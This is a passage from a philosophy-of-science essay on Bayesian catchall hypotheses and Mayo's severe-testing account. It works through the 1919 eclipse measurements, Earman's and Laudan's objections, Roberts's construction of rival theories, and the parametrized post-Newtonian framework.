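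Salmon acknowledges that his formula can only compare theories, not evaluate one by itself. His astronomical example shows why this matters. Ptolemy's system predicts that Venus will always look like a crescent, while Copernicus's predicts a wide range of phases, from a thin crescent to an almost full disk. Galileo saw the wide range through his telescope. Someone who compared only these two systems would therefore prefer Copernicus's by an infinite factor. But Tycho Brahe had proposed that the Sun goes around the Earth and the other planets go around the Sun. His system also accounts for the phases of Venus, and explains why the stars don't appear to shift. Salmon considers it clearly the best available theory until Newton's work.

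Salmon's formula can include Tycho's system in the comparison once someone has stated it. Before then, the infinite factor would have been correct, but it would not have indicated that a third system might do better. The wave and particle theories both failed to explain Brewster's dark lines, so comparing the two would not have revealed that the real problem was the lack of a third theory.

Savage took a similar approach to measuring the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might turn straight into gas without melting, or soften gradually like glass. Savage noted that a Bayesian can still calculate how probable each melting point is, given that there is one. The calculation leaves out the probability that there is no melting point and the probability of the thermometer reading in that case. This is a sensible way to report the measurement, as long as readers remember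 the condition. The statistician Egon Pearson, who also took part in the discussion with Barnard, suggested that Bayesians know their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

Barnard thought that Bayesians gave up their main advantage if they only compared hypotheses. Likelihoods already measure how strongly the data favor one stated hypothesis over another. Only probability is supposed to give the odds of a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe", and that requires the catchall. Salmon's ratio includes the priors, so it is more informative than a ratio of likelihoods. But anyone deciding whether to rely on H would also need to know how probable H is, which the ratio doesn't show. In the example with surprising evidence, H was 22.5 times as probable as its rival and could still have had a probability of only 0.05.

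### Making room for new theories

A Bayesian who gives all of her probability to the stated hypotheses leaves none for a theory proposed later. Under Bayes' theorem, a theory that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. In *Vindication*, Shimony restates a rule he calls the tempering condition, under which we should give any seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough for it to have a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. He credits the idea to the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys.

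The philosopher Paul Teller objected that Shimony hadn't said what counts as a serious proposal. He added that only experience could show whether serious proposals are more likely than others to be close to the truth. Shimony agreed that experience gives us rough criteria for a serious proposal, but he argued that any inference from past successes to future ones still goes beyond the evidence. He thought we have to be open to serious proposals because we would otherwise give up any chance of systematic knowledge. He made a similar argument about hidden errors in experiments, saying that inquiry would stop if the mere suspicion of an unspecified bias could undermine every check.

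That is a good reason to keep investigating, but it isn't evidence that the unspecified biases or rivals are improbable. The tempering condition also applies only after someone has proposed a theory, so it doesn't supply a catchall factor.

We can subtract the new theory's prior from the catchall's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes a separate hypothesis about the cause of patients' symptoms. John Earman, a philosopher of science, describes this subtraction as "shaving off" part of the catchall. He worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller priors. If the catchall starts at 0.1 and each new theory gets half of what is left, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets about 0.0001, which may be too little to give it a fair chance.

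In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) develop the idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They avoid Earman's worry by never giving the catchall's prior a number. They attribute this policy to Shimony. Salmon reports that Shimony wanted the prior to be fairly high, which is compatible with not giving it a number.

In their main example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If she started with equal priors, "careless" is now more than three million times as probable as "careful", and its posterior is almost exactly 1.

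But five positives out of five would be a strange result even for a careless kitchen. The inspector therefore thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. She already knows the evidence, so standard Bayesian theory has no way to count it in favor of a hypothesis that wasn't on her list when she took it into account. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second rule for changing probabilities, which applies when a new hypothesis arrives:

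1. The new hypothesis takes part of the catchall's prior, as if it had been on the list from the start.
2. The old hypotheses keep the same odds against one another.
3. Bayes' theorem then applies to the old evidence with the longer list.

With equal priors for all three hypotheses, "contaminated" is 3,125 times as probable as "careless". The probability of "careless" falls from almost 1 to about 0.0003, although "careless" is still more than three million times as probable as "careful". Even with a prior of only one in a thousand, "contaminated" would still be about six times as probable as "careless".

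All these posteriors assume that one of the stated hypotheses is true. Until someone proposes a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector leaves out the catchall and treats everything as conditional on her current list. When she changes the list, she brings the catchall back, with symbols in place of its prior and its factor. The symbols cancel when she compares two stated hypotheses but remain in the probability of any single one. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their theory therefore concerns only conditional belief. The theory describes well how a Bayesian can change her mind when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. But it leaves Barnard's question unanswered, because the inspector who was almost certain that the kitchen was careless could not tell how much that certainty depended on her list.

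Counting old evidence in favor of a new hypothesis is also risky. A standard Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis can expect her predictions to become as good as that hypothesis's as the data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that open-minded Bayesianism loses this guarantee, because people can keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to fit the data.

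Mayo's "gellerized" coin hypotheses are of this kind. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, such a hypothesis makes the data about a million times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis does, so with equal priors its posterior probability is about a million times as high. If it also predicts heads from now on, the next tail refutes it, but its inventor can then propose another. A Bayesian who gives each new hypothesis the same prior as the fair-coin hypothesis will never settle on the truth.

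Sterkenburg and de Heide propose treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the Bayesian herself did at the time. The old evidence then counts neither for it nor against it, so only new data can support it. This stops the tailored coin hypotheses, but it also prevents the inspector from counting her five positive results as evidence that the strips are contaminated, which seems too strict.

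She can make up for this with another test, such as dipping a strip in freshly boiled water. Suppose she gives "contaminated" a probability of one third, and a good strip has a 1 per cent chance of a false positive in clean water. If the strip is positive, the probability of contamination rises to 0.98. This figure still depends on one of her three hypotheses being true, but a bottle of spoiled testing solution could have produced the same result.

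## Earman's objection and the 1919 eclipse test

Unstated rivals cause trouble for Mayo's criterion too, as Earman argued in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), in a passage that Mayo quotes in her 1996 book. His example was the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, when British astronomers measured how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun. The result agreed with Einstein's general theory of relativity. Popper admired the test because the prediction was risky. *Where Are Fisher, Neyman, Pearson in 1919?* (2025), a post on Mayo's blog, quotes Popper's remark that the theory would simply have been refuted if the effect had been absent.

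Earman's objection can be set out in four steps:

1. By Mayo's criterion, general relativity passed a severe test only if the astronomers would probably have found a different deflection had the theory been false.
2. General relativity is false if any other theory of gravity is true, including theories that nobody has stated.
3. In 1919 physicists had explored very few of the possible theories, so they couldn't be confident that none of the others predicted the same deflection.
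4. If one of those others were true, the astronomers would have found the same deflection anyway.

It follows that nobody in 1919 could be confident that general relativity had passed a severe test.

Mayo's worst-case rule makes the objection stronger. Suppose general relativity passes whenever the measured deflection lies within two standard errors of its prediction. If the true theory is a rival with the same prediction, general relativity still passes 95 per cent of the time, so the test's severity is at most 0.05. One such rival is enough to set this limit, however implausible it is. Earman thought there were endlessly many, which would make the severity low and not just unknown.

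At least one such rival appeared soon after, in 1922, when the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of gravity. According to a gravitation textbook reproduced in Impearls' *Innumerable as the Starrs of Night* (2004), Whitehead's theory made exactly the same predictions as Einstein's for the four standard tests of relativity, including the bending of light, and nobody found a fatal flaw in it until 1971. The physicist Clifford Will names four more theories that the early, imprecise tests also seemed to confirm.

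### The predictions and the photographs

The official report of the expeditions is by Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organized the work, and Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer, was the leading British supporter of relativity. They wanted to distinguish three possibilities for a star whose light just grazes the edge of the Sun:

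- Gravity doesn't affect light, and the star appears in its usual place.
- Light falls like ordinary matter under Newton's law, and the star appears 0.87 arcseconds further from the Sun.
- General relativity is right, and the star appears 1.75 arcseconds further from the Sun.

An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and 1.75 arcseconds is roughly the width of a small coin seen from 2.5 kilometres away. In *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, Kennefick (2009) explains why one prediction is twice the other. In general relativity, light falls towards the Sun much as it does in Newton's theory, but the Sun also curves the space around it, which doubles the deflection.

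Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, and even then the glow of the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, hides the closest ones, so the astronomers had to use stars at least two solar radii from the Sun's centre. The deflection halves when the distance doubles, so the two predictions for the closest of these stars were about 0.87 and 0.44 arcseconds. On the plates with the largest scale, the difference between them was about an eightieth of a millimetre.

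One expedition went to Sobral in northern Brazil and the other, with Eddington, to the island of Principe off West Africa. Both photographed the stars around the Sun during the eclipse and compared the plates with photographs of the same stars taken at night, when the Sun was away from them.

The main difficulty was that two photographs of the same stars can differ in magnification. Like the Sun's gravity, a small increase in magnification moves the stars outwards. But gravity has the largest effect on the stars closest to the Sun, while magnification has the largest effect on those furthest from the centre of the plate. With enough sharp images, the astronomers could separate the two effects using least squares, which finds the combination that best fits all the measured positions.

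At Principe, clouds hid the stars on all but a few plates. Only two gave usable results, with five stars on each, too few to measure both the deflection and the magnification well. Eddington therefore took the magnification from "check plates" of a different part of the sky, photographed at night in both Oxford and Principe. The check plates also served as a control, because a false deflection produced by the telescope should have appeared on them too. They showed nothing comparable.

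### The measured deflections

The expeditions used three instruments. Two had astrographic lenses, designed for mapping wide areas of the sky. The third had a 4-inch lens and went to Sobral as a backup.

| | Sobral, 4-inch lens | Principe, astrographic lens | Sobral, astrographic lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse plates taken | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Plates used for the result | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Deflection at the Sun's edge, in arcseconds | 1.98 | 1.61 | 0.93 |
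| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.45 | none given |

Dyson and colleagues reported "probable errors" of 0.12 and 0.30 for the first two results. A measurement has an even chance of falling within one probable error of the true value. The table gives the equivalent standard errors, which Mayo (1996) uses to calculate severity in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, a chapter of the same book.

The result from the 4-inch lens is more than six standard errors above the Newtonian value of 0.87, so the claim that the deflection is greater than 0.87 passes with a severity of practically 1. The Principe result is about 1.6 standard errors above 0.87, which gives the same claim a severity of 0.95.

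The Principe figure is less secure than that suggests, because it depends on the magnification Eddington took from the check plates. Dyson and colleagues calculated that using the largest value from those plates, instead of the average, would have reduced the deflection by 0.52 arcseconds. The result would then have been about 1.09 arcseconds, much closer to Newton's prediction than to Einstein's. They described the Principe result as pointing to Einstein's value "perhaps with some uncertainty" and relied mainly on the 4-inch lens.

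The 4-inch plates support the claims that the deflection is more than 1.62 and that it is less than 2.34, each with a severity of 0.98. Einstein's prediction of 1.75 lies in this range, but so does 2.2. The plates therefore severely tested the claim that the deflection is roughly what Einstein predicted, but not the claim that it is exactly 1.75.

The same plates gave a rough check on how the deflection decreases with distance from the Sun. The table lists the seven stars from nearest to furthest, with deflections in arcseconds. The Newtonian figures are half of Einstein's.

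| Star | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Einstein | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Observed | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Six of the seven are closer to Einstein's prediction. The exception is the star furthest from the Sun, where the two predictions differ least.

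### The discarded plates

The third result, 0.93, is close to the Newtonian value, and Dyson and colleagues gave it little weight. Twelve years before *Bayes or Bust?*, Earman and Glymour (1980) had examined the history of the expeditions in *Relativity and eclipses*. Mayo reports that they accused Dyson and Eddington of throwing out a good part of the data. They thought the discarded plates deserved about as much weight as the ones from Principe, and they found no decisive reason to reject one set and keep the other.

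If the charge is right, the severity figures above are too high, for the same reason that a tea taster's best score from ten attempts is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

Dyson and colleagues cited a fault in the instrument as their reason. At Sobral, a moving mirror reflected the sky into each telescope. At 3 a.m. the day after the eclipse, the observers developed four of the astrographic plates and noted a serious change of focus, which they blamed on the Sun's heat expanding the mirror unevenly. They doubted they could get much from the plates. When they took the comparison photographs in July, the telescope was back in focus, although nobody had adjusted it.

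The blurred images made it hard to separate deflection from a change in magnification. The best measurements from these plates gave only the sum of the two effects, about 1.69 arcseconds. The plates seemed to show a large change in magnification, accounting for about 0.76 arcseconds, which left 0.93 for the deflection. But if the heat had only blurred the images, the change in magnification would have been the small one expected from the Earth's atmosphere and motion. The deflection would then have been 1.52 arcseconds, which is closer to Einstein's value.

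Kennefick thinks the astronomers had good reason to set the plates aside, because they could get the Newtonian value only by assuming that the telescope had malfunctioned and its magnification had changed during the eclipse. Mayo's reason is that the plates gave no usable standard error, since least squares needs a precise value for the change in magnification. I find her reason more convincing, because a real change in magnification would not have mattered if the astronomers could have measured it accurately.

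Kennefick also shows that Dyson, not Eddington, probably made the decision. Dyson's handwriting appears throughout the surviving calculations for Sobral, and Eddington's doesn't appear. Dyson had been sceptical of relativity and later wrote that the result was contrary to his expectations.

The observers recorded the blurring on the astrographic plates before anyone had measured a deflection, so they didn't invent it to explain away the result. But Dyson's team measured those plates first and set them aside only after the 4-inch plates disagreed. We can't know whether they would have done the same if the blurred plates had given 1.75 arcseconds.

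The conclusion doesn't depend on this. If we give the discarded value the same weight as the Principe one, the weighted average of all three results is about 1.8 arcseconds, still about six standard errors above the Newtonian value. Averaging is a poor way to correct for a faulty instrument, but it shows that leaving the plates out didn't create the disagreement with Newton. Dyson and colleagues also published the 0.93 figure and the measurements behind it, so they didn't hide the discrepancy.

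In 1979 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine. They got a deflection of 1.90 ± 0.11 arcseconds from the 4-inch lens plates and 1.55 ± 0.34 arcseconds from the astrographic plates. With the new measurement, even the discarded astrographic plates support a deflection greater than the Newtonian value with a severity of about 0.98.

### Other causes of the deflection

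A deflection of the right size could still have had a cause other than the one Einstein proposed. Mayo treats identifying the cause as a separate stage of the test, and it was the more controversial one at the time. Several physicists accepted the measurement but looked for an explanation that would save Newton's law. The check plates couldn't identify the cause, because the astronomers took them at night, without the Sun or the Moon's shadow.

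One suggestion was that gas around the Sun bent the light, as a lens does. Dyson and colleagues calculated how much gas this would take. At one solar radius above the surface, the gas would have to bend light as strongly as air at about 1/140 of normal atmospheric pressure, which they considered out of the question. The physicist F. A. Lindemann added that so much gas would make the corona far brighter than it is, and that comets passing through it should have burned up.

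Alexander Anderson proposed that the Moon's shadow had cooled the Earth's atmosphere and so changed the path of the starlight. Eddington answered that this would require a much larger drop in temperature than anyone had observed. At Sobral, the temperature fell by less than 2 degrees Fahrenheit in the quarter of an hour before the total eclipse, and at Principe it didn't noticeably fall. Mayo notes that the shadow might still explain why the deflection measured at Sobral was somewhat high.

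Before the eclipse, Oliver Lodge had promised that if the measurements matched Einstein's value, he would save Newton's law by giving the ether special properties near the Sun. Lindemann had considered a similar idea. It could explain both the bending of light and a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's law doesn't predict, but only by using a different value for the same constant in each case. Mayo objects to such explanations because anyone free to change a constant from one case to the next can make almost any hypothesis pass, whether or not it is true. Her objection is not that the explanations were devised to fit the data.

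By 1921 most of the doubters had given up. Harold Jeffreys, one of the last, argued that the motions of the planets, the drift in Mercury's orbit and the deflection of starlight together left Einstein's theory as the only possibility. He claimed too much, because Whitehead's theory, published soon afterwards, agreed with Einstein's on both Mercury and starlight. The three facts did, however, fix the numbers that any successful theory of gravity would have to reproduce.

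### Mayo's reply

Mayo answers Earman that the astronomers were testing something narrower than the whole of general relativity. On her account, they wanted to know whether starlight is deflected by about the amount Einstein predicted, whether gravity is the cause, and whether anything else causes an appreciable part of the effect.

The rivals to a claim are the other answers to the question being tested. If the claim is that the deflection is about 1.75 arcseconds, its rivals are other values, such as 0 and 0.87. Whitehead's theory contradicts general relativity, but it also predicts 1.75, so it is not a rival to this claim, and its existence can't lower the severity of the test that the claim passed. Mayo describes theories like Whitehead's as belonging to a higher level than the hypothesis under test.

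Mayo illustrates this with a teacher who concludes from a perfect score on the final exam that Mary knows her geography. A sceptic objects that endless theories of childhood learning would predict the same score, such as theories that credit the new textbook or the school's efforts to encourage girls to compete. The teacher replies that the exam wasn't testing any of those theories, and that Mary knows her geography whichever of them explains it.

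Mayo concludes that the astronomers did not need a catchall factor, the probability of their result if general relativity is false. She reads Earman as agreeing that a low catchall factor is desirable, since the lower it is, the more the evidence confirms the theory for a Bayesian. But he objects that nobody can show that it is low. Mayo thinks this is a difficulty for Bayesians, who measure what we have learned about a theory by the change in its probability and so have to include the whole theory and its denial in the calculation.

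An error statistician can instead learn about a theory by testing one part of it. The eclipse results showed how far general relativity was right about the deflection of light, and Mayo counts this as learning something about the theory even though they didn't test all of it. She recommends breaking a large problem into questions narrow enough that we can list every possible answer to each one, so that "not-H" covers only the other answers to the same question.

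### How far the reply succeeds

For the size of the deflection, the reply works. As with the water temperature, one calculation at the boundary covers every possible value. The result also holds whichever theory of gravity is true. Someone planning to observe the next eclipse, in 1922, could expect a deflection of between about 1.6 and 2.3 arcseconds without having to choose between Einstein and an unknown rival. (The Lick Observatory's measurements at that eclipse did agree with those of 1919.)

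The question of what caused the deflection is harder, because nobody can list every possible cause. Asking a narrower question reduced the problem of unstated rivals but didn't remove it. The physicists could exclude some causes as a group, much as Perrin did. Lindemann's argument about comets, for example, applies to any gas dense enough to bend the light, whatever it is made of. But these arguments didn't cover an unknown cause that involved neither gas nor the Earth's atmosphere. The claim that gravity bent the light was well supported, but we can't give it a severity of 0.98, as we can for the claim that the deflection exceeds 1.62.

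Mayo is also a little unfair to Bayesians. They can ask the narrow question too, by spreading their prior probability over the possible deflections, and then they don't need a catchall factor for theories of gravity either. They can even put limits on the probability of the whole theory without one. Suppose a physicist gives general relativity a prior probability of 0.3, Newton's theory 0.3 and all other theories 0.4, and learns only that the 4-inch result was within two standard errors of 1.75. No theory can make that result more probable than one that predicts exactly 1.75, as general relativity does. In the worst case, all the other theories also predict 1.75, so the result practically eliminates only Newton's theory, and the probability of general relativity rises to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If none of the others predicts a value near 1.75, it rises almost to 1. The physicist therefore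 knows that the eclipse result supports general relativity, but not how strongly.

Avoiding the catchall factor would not have made the eclipse test a severe test of general relativity itself, because a single rival that predicts the same deflection prevents this even if the catchall factor is low. Mayo's answer therefore depends entirely on replacing the claim that general relativity is true with a narrower one.

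Mayo accepts Earman's conclusion. In her chapter on the eclipse, she says that the observations didn't severely test other conceptions of space and time that would agree with Einstein's law, and that scientists didn't even regard them as a test of his full theory. In *How about Bust?*, Laudan (1997) complains that she has changed the subject, since Earman had asked about general relativity, not the deflection of light.

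In her defence, the astronomers drew the same distinction. General relativity also predicts that lines in the spectrum of sunlight should be shifted slightly towards the red, and the measurements available in 1919 had failed to confirm this. Dyson and colleagues acknowledged that the theory would need considerable changes if the failure proved final, but they thought Einstein's law for the paths of planets and light would stand either way.

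## Whether a whole theory can be severely tested

Mayo answered Earman by replacing general relativity with a narrower claim, and Laudan thinks this gives up what scientists most want from a test. Laudan asks whether the theory's success with starlight should make us more confident in its predictions about gravitational waves or black holes. If the eclipse observations tested only the size of the deflection, the answer seems to be no. Similarly, on Mayo's account, the discovery of Neptune in 1846 was not a severe test of Newtonian mechanics, even though astronomers had used the theory to work out where an unseen planet must be disturbing the orbit of Uranus.

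Laudan also argues that severity has its own catchall problem, because Mayo, like a Bayesian, faces an indefinitely long list of rivals to a general theory. Mayo replies that her narrow questions avoid this problem, and that their answers can accumulate until scientists can say that several related hypotheses are correct. Laudan doubts that these answers could ever add up to a verdict on the theory, since countless general theories fit all the narrow claims that have passed.

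Severely tested claims can be combined without losing severity. Suppose ten claims each pass a test that they would pass at most 2 per cent of the time if they were false. If the combined claim that all ten are true is false, at least one of them is false and had at most a 2 per cent chance of passing. The chance that all ten would pass is therefore also at most 2 per cent, so the combined claim has a severity of at least 0.98. By contrast, ten claims that each have a probability of 0.98 could have a joint probability as low as 0.80. But a general theory has content beyond any list of tested claims, and Laudan is asking about that further content.

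### Beating the known rivals

Laudan proposes judging a theory only against its known rivals, adding new ones as people state them. He would call a theory severely tested if it has survived tests that those rivals failed, and they have not survived any that it failed. The theory may have unsolved problems as long as its rivals share them. On this view, a success in one area counts, provisionally, for the whole theory. The discovery of Neptune, for example, was evidence that Newtonian mechanics in general was better than its rivals, as well as evidence that there was a large planet beyond Uranus.

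Mayo objects that beating the known rivals is neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe test. It isn't sufficient because a hypothesis can do better than its rivals and still be poorly tested, just as a student can come top of her class in a geography exam and still know only twenty state capitals. The laetrile hypothesis, for example, beat its rival without anyone testing laetrile.

Mayo also thinks the comparison skips an earlier step. Before physicists could count the 1919 result against Newton's theory, they had to find out whether something else, such as the Moon's shadow, had bent the light. They tested each suggested cause separately, and knowing which theory had the better overall record would not have helped them.

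Laudan could accept this and make his comparison afterwards. But the comparison, like Salmon's ratio, would not show how far we can rely on the winning theory. In 1900 Newton's law of gravity had no serious rival, and by the end of 1915 it had one that did better, although most of the evidence was the same. A comparison whose result can change when someone thinks of a new theory is more useful for deciding which theory to work on than which one to trust.

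### A recipe for rivals

*Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, by the philosopher John Roberts, shows how to construct a troublesome rival to any general theory. Roberts begins with Newton's law of gravitation. General relativity predicts the same results, within the precision of the instruments of the time, for every test that Newton's law passed. If general relativity is true, Newton's law would have passed those tests despite being false, so none of them was severe. This holds even though nobody had thought of general relativity when most of the tests took place.

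Roberts adds that Newton's law of gravity as a whole would not have been severely tested even if it had passed every test, including the one it failed on Mercury's orbit. Under the law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but the exponent could vary from place to place and merely happen to be 2 throughout the solar system, where all the tests took place.

The general recipe has three steps:

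1. Take a theory, T, whose laws cover all of space and time. All the tests it has passed took place within some limited region.
2. Add an extra field to T. Where the field is weak, bodies move as T predicts, and where it is strong, they move quite differently.
3. Suppose that the field is weak throughout the tested region.

The resulting theory contradicts T but predicts that T will pass every test anyone has carried out. The severity of T against this rival is practically zero, and so is T's overall severity, because the worst case determines it. An unusually close fit between T and the data doesn't help, since it would be just as probable if the rival were true. The rival hasn't passed a severe test either, because T would have produced the same results.

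A warehouse inspector faces the same problem. Suppose she picks 50 bottles at random from the front half of the warehouse and finds none cracked. If a tenth of the bottles there were cracked, she would have had a 0.995 probability of finding at least one, so she has good evidence that fewer than a tenth are. But she would have got the same result even if every bottle in the back half were cracked. The claim that fewer than a tenth of all the bottles are cracked therefore has a severity of zero.

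### From photographs to general relativity

Mayo could accept this and still hold that scientists learn about a theory by checking it for particular errors, such as a wrong figure for the deflection of light. To examine how much such checks can establish, Roberts lists six claims that the 1919 eclipse might support, shown in the table from weakest to strongest. Each claim needs its own assumptions and those in the rows above it.

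| Claim | Further assumption |
|---|---|
| The stars' apparent positions differed between the eclipse and comparison plates by about the predicted amount | Measurement errors were random and the photographic method was reliable |
| During the eclipse, the light was deflected by about the predicted amount as it passed the Sun | Nothing elsewhere on its path bent the light reaching one set of plates and not the other |
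| Light passing the Sun is always deflected by about that amount | Nothing unusual was happening at the Sun that day |
| The Sun's gravity always deflects it by about that amount | No other cause near the Sun had an appreciable effect |
| General relativity is right about how gravity deflects light everywhere | Gravity elsewhere acts on light as it does near the Sun |
| General relativity is true | The rest of the theory is right as well |

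The claims in the last two rows cover all of space and time, so the recipe can be used to construct a rival to each. For the other claims, Roberts asks whether the assumptions must themselves have passed severe tests. If they only need to be true, a test could give us good evidence when we have no reason to think it does, which is not what Mayo wants. If they must have passed severe tests, even the claim about the light during the eclipse is hard to test severely. A dust cloud with strange optical properties might have drifted between the Sun and the Earth and acted as a lens. To exclude this kind of error severely, astronomers would have to exclude every possible cause, known or unknown, at every point between the telescope and the stars. Only the claim about the plates seems to avoid this problem, and we learn little about general relativity from it.

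Roberts overstates the difficulty for the middle rows, because the astronomers measured more than a single number. A stray cloud could have produced the pattern of shifts they found only if it was centred on the Sun as seen from the Earth and bent the light by the right amount at each distance. It would also have to have returned for the 1922 eclipse and again in the 1970s, when radio astronomers measured the deflection without needing an eclipse. Mayo (2010) points out in *Learning from Error* that the radio measurements were far better than the eclipse tests at detecting errors. Together these observations exclude most stray causes as a group, much as Perrin excluded causes outside the liquid. But they all concerned light passing the Sun, so they don't help with the last two rows.

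### Ten numbers for a theory of gravity

Another way to learn about a theory is to narrow down which theories could be true. Mayo models this approach on the work of the physicists Kip Thorne and Clifford Will, who in 1971 began a programme to classify theories of gravity, including possible theories that nobody had proposed.

Their method, the parametrized post-Newtonian framework, covers "metric" theories, which treat gravity as an effect of the geometry of space and time instead of as a force. General relativity is one of them. Where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, the equations of motion of all metric theories have the same form and differ only in the values of ten numbers. Each theory therefore corresponds to a point in a ten-dimensional space, and each experiment excludes part of that space.

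One of the numbers, γ (gamma), describes how much a mass curves the space around it. A star's light that just grazes the Sun should be deflected by

1.75 × (1 + γ)/2 arcseconds

In general relativity γ is 1, and a γ of 0 would give the Newtonian deflection. The best plates from 1919 supported a γ between about 0.85 and 1.67. This counts against every metric theory with a γ outside that range, including theories no one has thought of. Other observations can separate theories that agree on γ. Whitehead's theory, for example, agrees with Einstein's on the deflection of light but makes false predictions about the tides.

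This is the closest anyone in the dispute comes to testing a theory severely against rivals nobody has stated. Mayo, in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, stresses that physicists built the framework to avoid accepting general relativity too early. If the claim about each of the ten numbers passes a severe test, so does the combined claim about all ten, for the reason given earlier. However, even exact values for all ten would not distinguish between theories that agree where gravity is weak but differ where it is strong.

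The philosopher Casey McCoy divides reasoning by elimination into two steps, listing the possibilities and then excluding them with evidence, and notes that either step can fail. The post-Newtonian framework makes the excluding systematic, but it lists only metric theories. It therefore assumes the Einstein equivalence principle, which every metric theory implies and no other theory does. The principle has three parts:

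- The path of a freely falling body does not depend on what the body is made of.
- The result of an experiment that doesn't involve gravity, in a freely falling laboratory, does not depend on how fast the laboratory is moving.
- Nor does it depend on where or when the experiment takes place.

As Roberts points out, the claim that the true theory lies in some small part of the ten-dimensional space combines eleven claims, one about each of the ten numbers and one about the equivalence principle. If the equivalence principle hasn't passed a severe test, the combined claim hasn't either.

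Physicists have tested the first part of the principle with great precision. Eötvös experiments compare how two materials accelerate under gravity. The Eötvös ratio, η (eta), is the difference between their accelerations divided by the average, so it is 0 if the principle holds. By 1993 experiments had shown that η was below 10⁻¹² for some materials. At that limit, if two objects were dropped together, one would be ahead by about the width of an atom after 100 metres.

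But the principle covers all matter everywhere, and Roberts describes two ways it could be false despite these results. The ratio might differ from 0 for a kind of matter that nobody has tested, perhaps because it is rare in our galaxy. Or it might differ from 0 in other parts of the universe, if it depends on a field that is negligible here. In either case the experiments would have given the same results, so they were not severe tests of the principle.

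A rival that agrees with a theory in every past test can be a serious proposal, and can lead to a new severe test. Laboratory objects are too small for their own gravity to matter much, so Eötvös experiments couldn't show whether the equivalence principle also holds for bodies the size of planets. *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, which Mayo wrote with the statistician David Cox, describes how rivals to general relativity in the 1960s predicted that the Earth and the Moon would fall towards the Sun at slightly different rates. Physicists call this the Nordtvedt effect. General relativity predicts no difference. Physicists tested the prediction by timing laser pulses reflected from the Moon. The test would very probably have revealed a difference of the predicted size, but they found none.

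### Rigged rivals

Mayo has a general answer to the objection that some other hypothesis would always explain the results equally well. She calls a rival to hypothesis H rigged if it agrees, by definition, with any result that would let H pass. The philosopher Richard Miller's example is the hypothesis that bacteria occasionally arise spontaneously, but only when nobody is observing them. In the weighing example, a rigged rival would be that the scales work for objects of known weight but together mislead us about everything else.

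Mayo objects to the practice of raising such rivals. Someone can respond to any passed test by saying that a rigged rival might be true instead. This response is available whether the hypothesis is true or false, so it doesn't help anyone find out which it is. If H is true, a person who always responds this way will never recognize it. People protect the claim that psychic powers exist in the same way when they say the powers disappear whenever scientists are watching.

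This is a good reason to keep H and not to regard the rigged rival as equally well supported. But H's severity is practically zero by the worst-case rule, because H would pass every test if the rigged rival were true. Mayo says we can still argue that the passing results would be very improbable if H were false. If "H is false" includes the rigged rival, this can be true only as an average that gives the rival little weight, and Mayo doesn't accept such weights. Her argument works only if we leave rigged rivals out of the denial of H before calculating severity. That seems reasonable, since no test could count for or against them, but anyone who leaves them out should say so.

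Roberts's rival theories are different, because they make predictions about places and conditions that nobody has tested. If the exponent in Newton's law varied from one galaxy to another, the motions of distant stars could reveal it. A physicist who dismissed every theory that matched Newton's law in all the tests the law had passed would have dismissed general relativity. Mayo's definition therefore doesn't cover these rivals and gives us no reason to leave them out.

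Her complaint does apply to one way of using the recipe. Suppose the warehouse inspector opens another section and finds nothing cracked, and a critic says the cracked bottles must be in the sections she hasn't opened. She could check this, but a critic who says it after every inspection will say it about a sound warehouse as often as about a bad one. If the critic concludes that the warehouse probably contains cracked bottles, the method is unreliable. Roberts concludes only that nobody has tested the unopened sections, which is true after every inspection.

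Some rivals to general relativity are harder to distinguish from it than Roberts's are. General relativity attributes gravity to the curvature of space-time. Two other theories attribute it to different geometrical properties, torsion and non-metricity, and physicists call the three theories the "geometric trinity". *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) shows that all three would pass both the classic and the modern tests of general relativity. Mayo conceded in 1996 that severity can't choose between two hypotheses if every possible test is equally likely to pass either one, but she thought such pairs were rare outside a few disputed cases in physics. The trinity is such a case, and it involves the theory Earman chose. One could reply that the three are versions of a single theory, in which case a test could still support what they have in common.

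### Arguments from coincidence

Alan Chalmers, a philosopher of science, agrees that general theories can't pass severe tests in Mayo's sense, but he concludes that her standard is too strict. As Mayo reports his view, scientists are right to accept a theory as true when it correctly predicts a wide variety of otherwise unconnected results, provided that nobody adjusted its details to fit them. On this account, such success would be too much of a coincidence if the theory were false.

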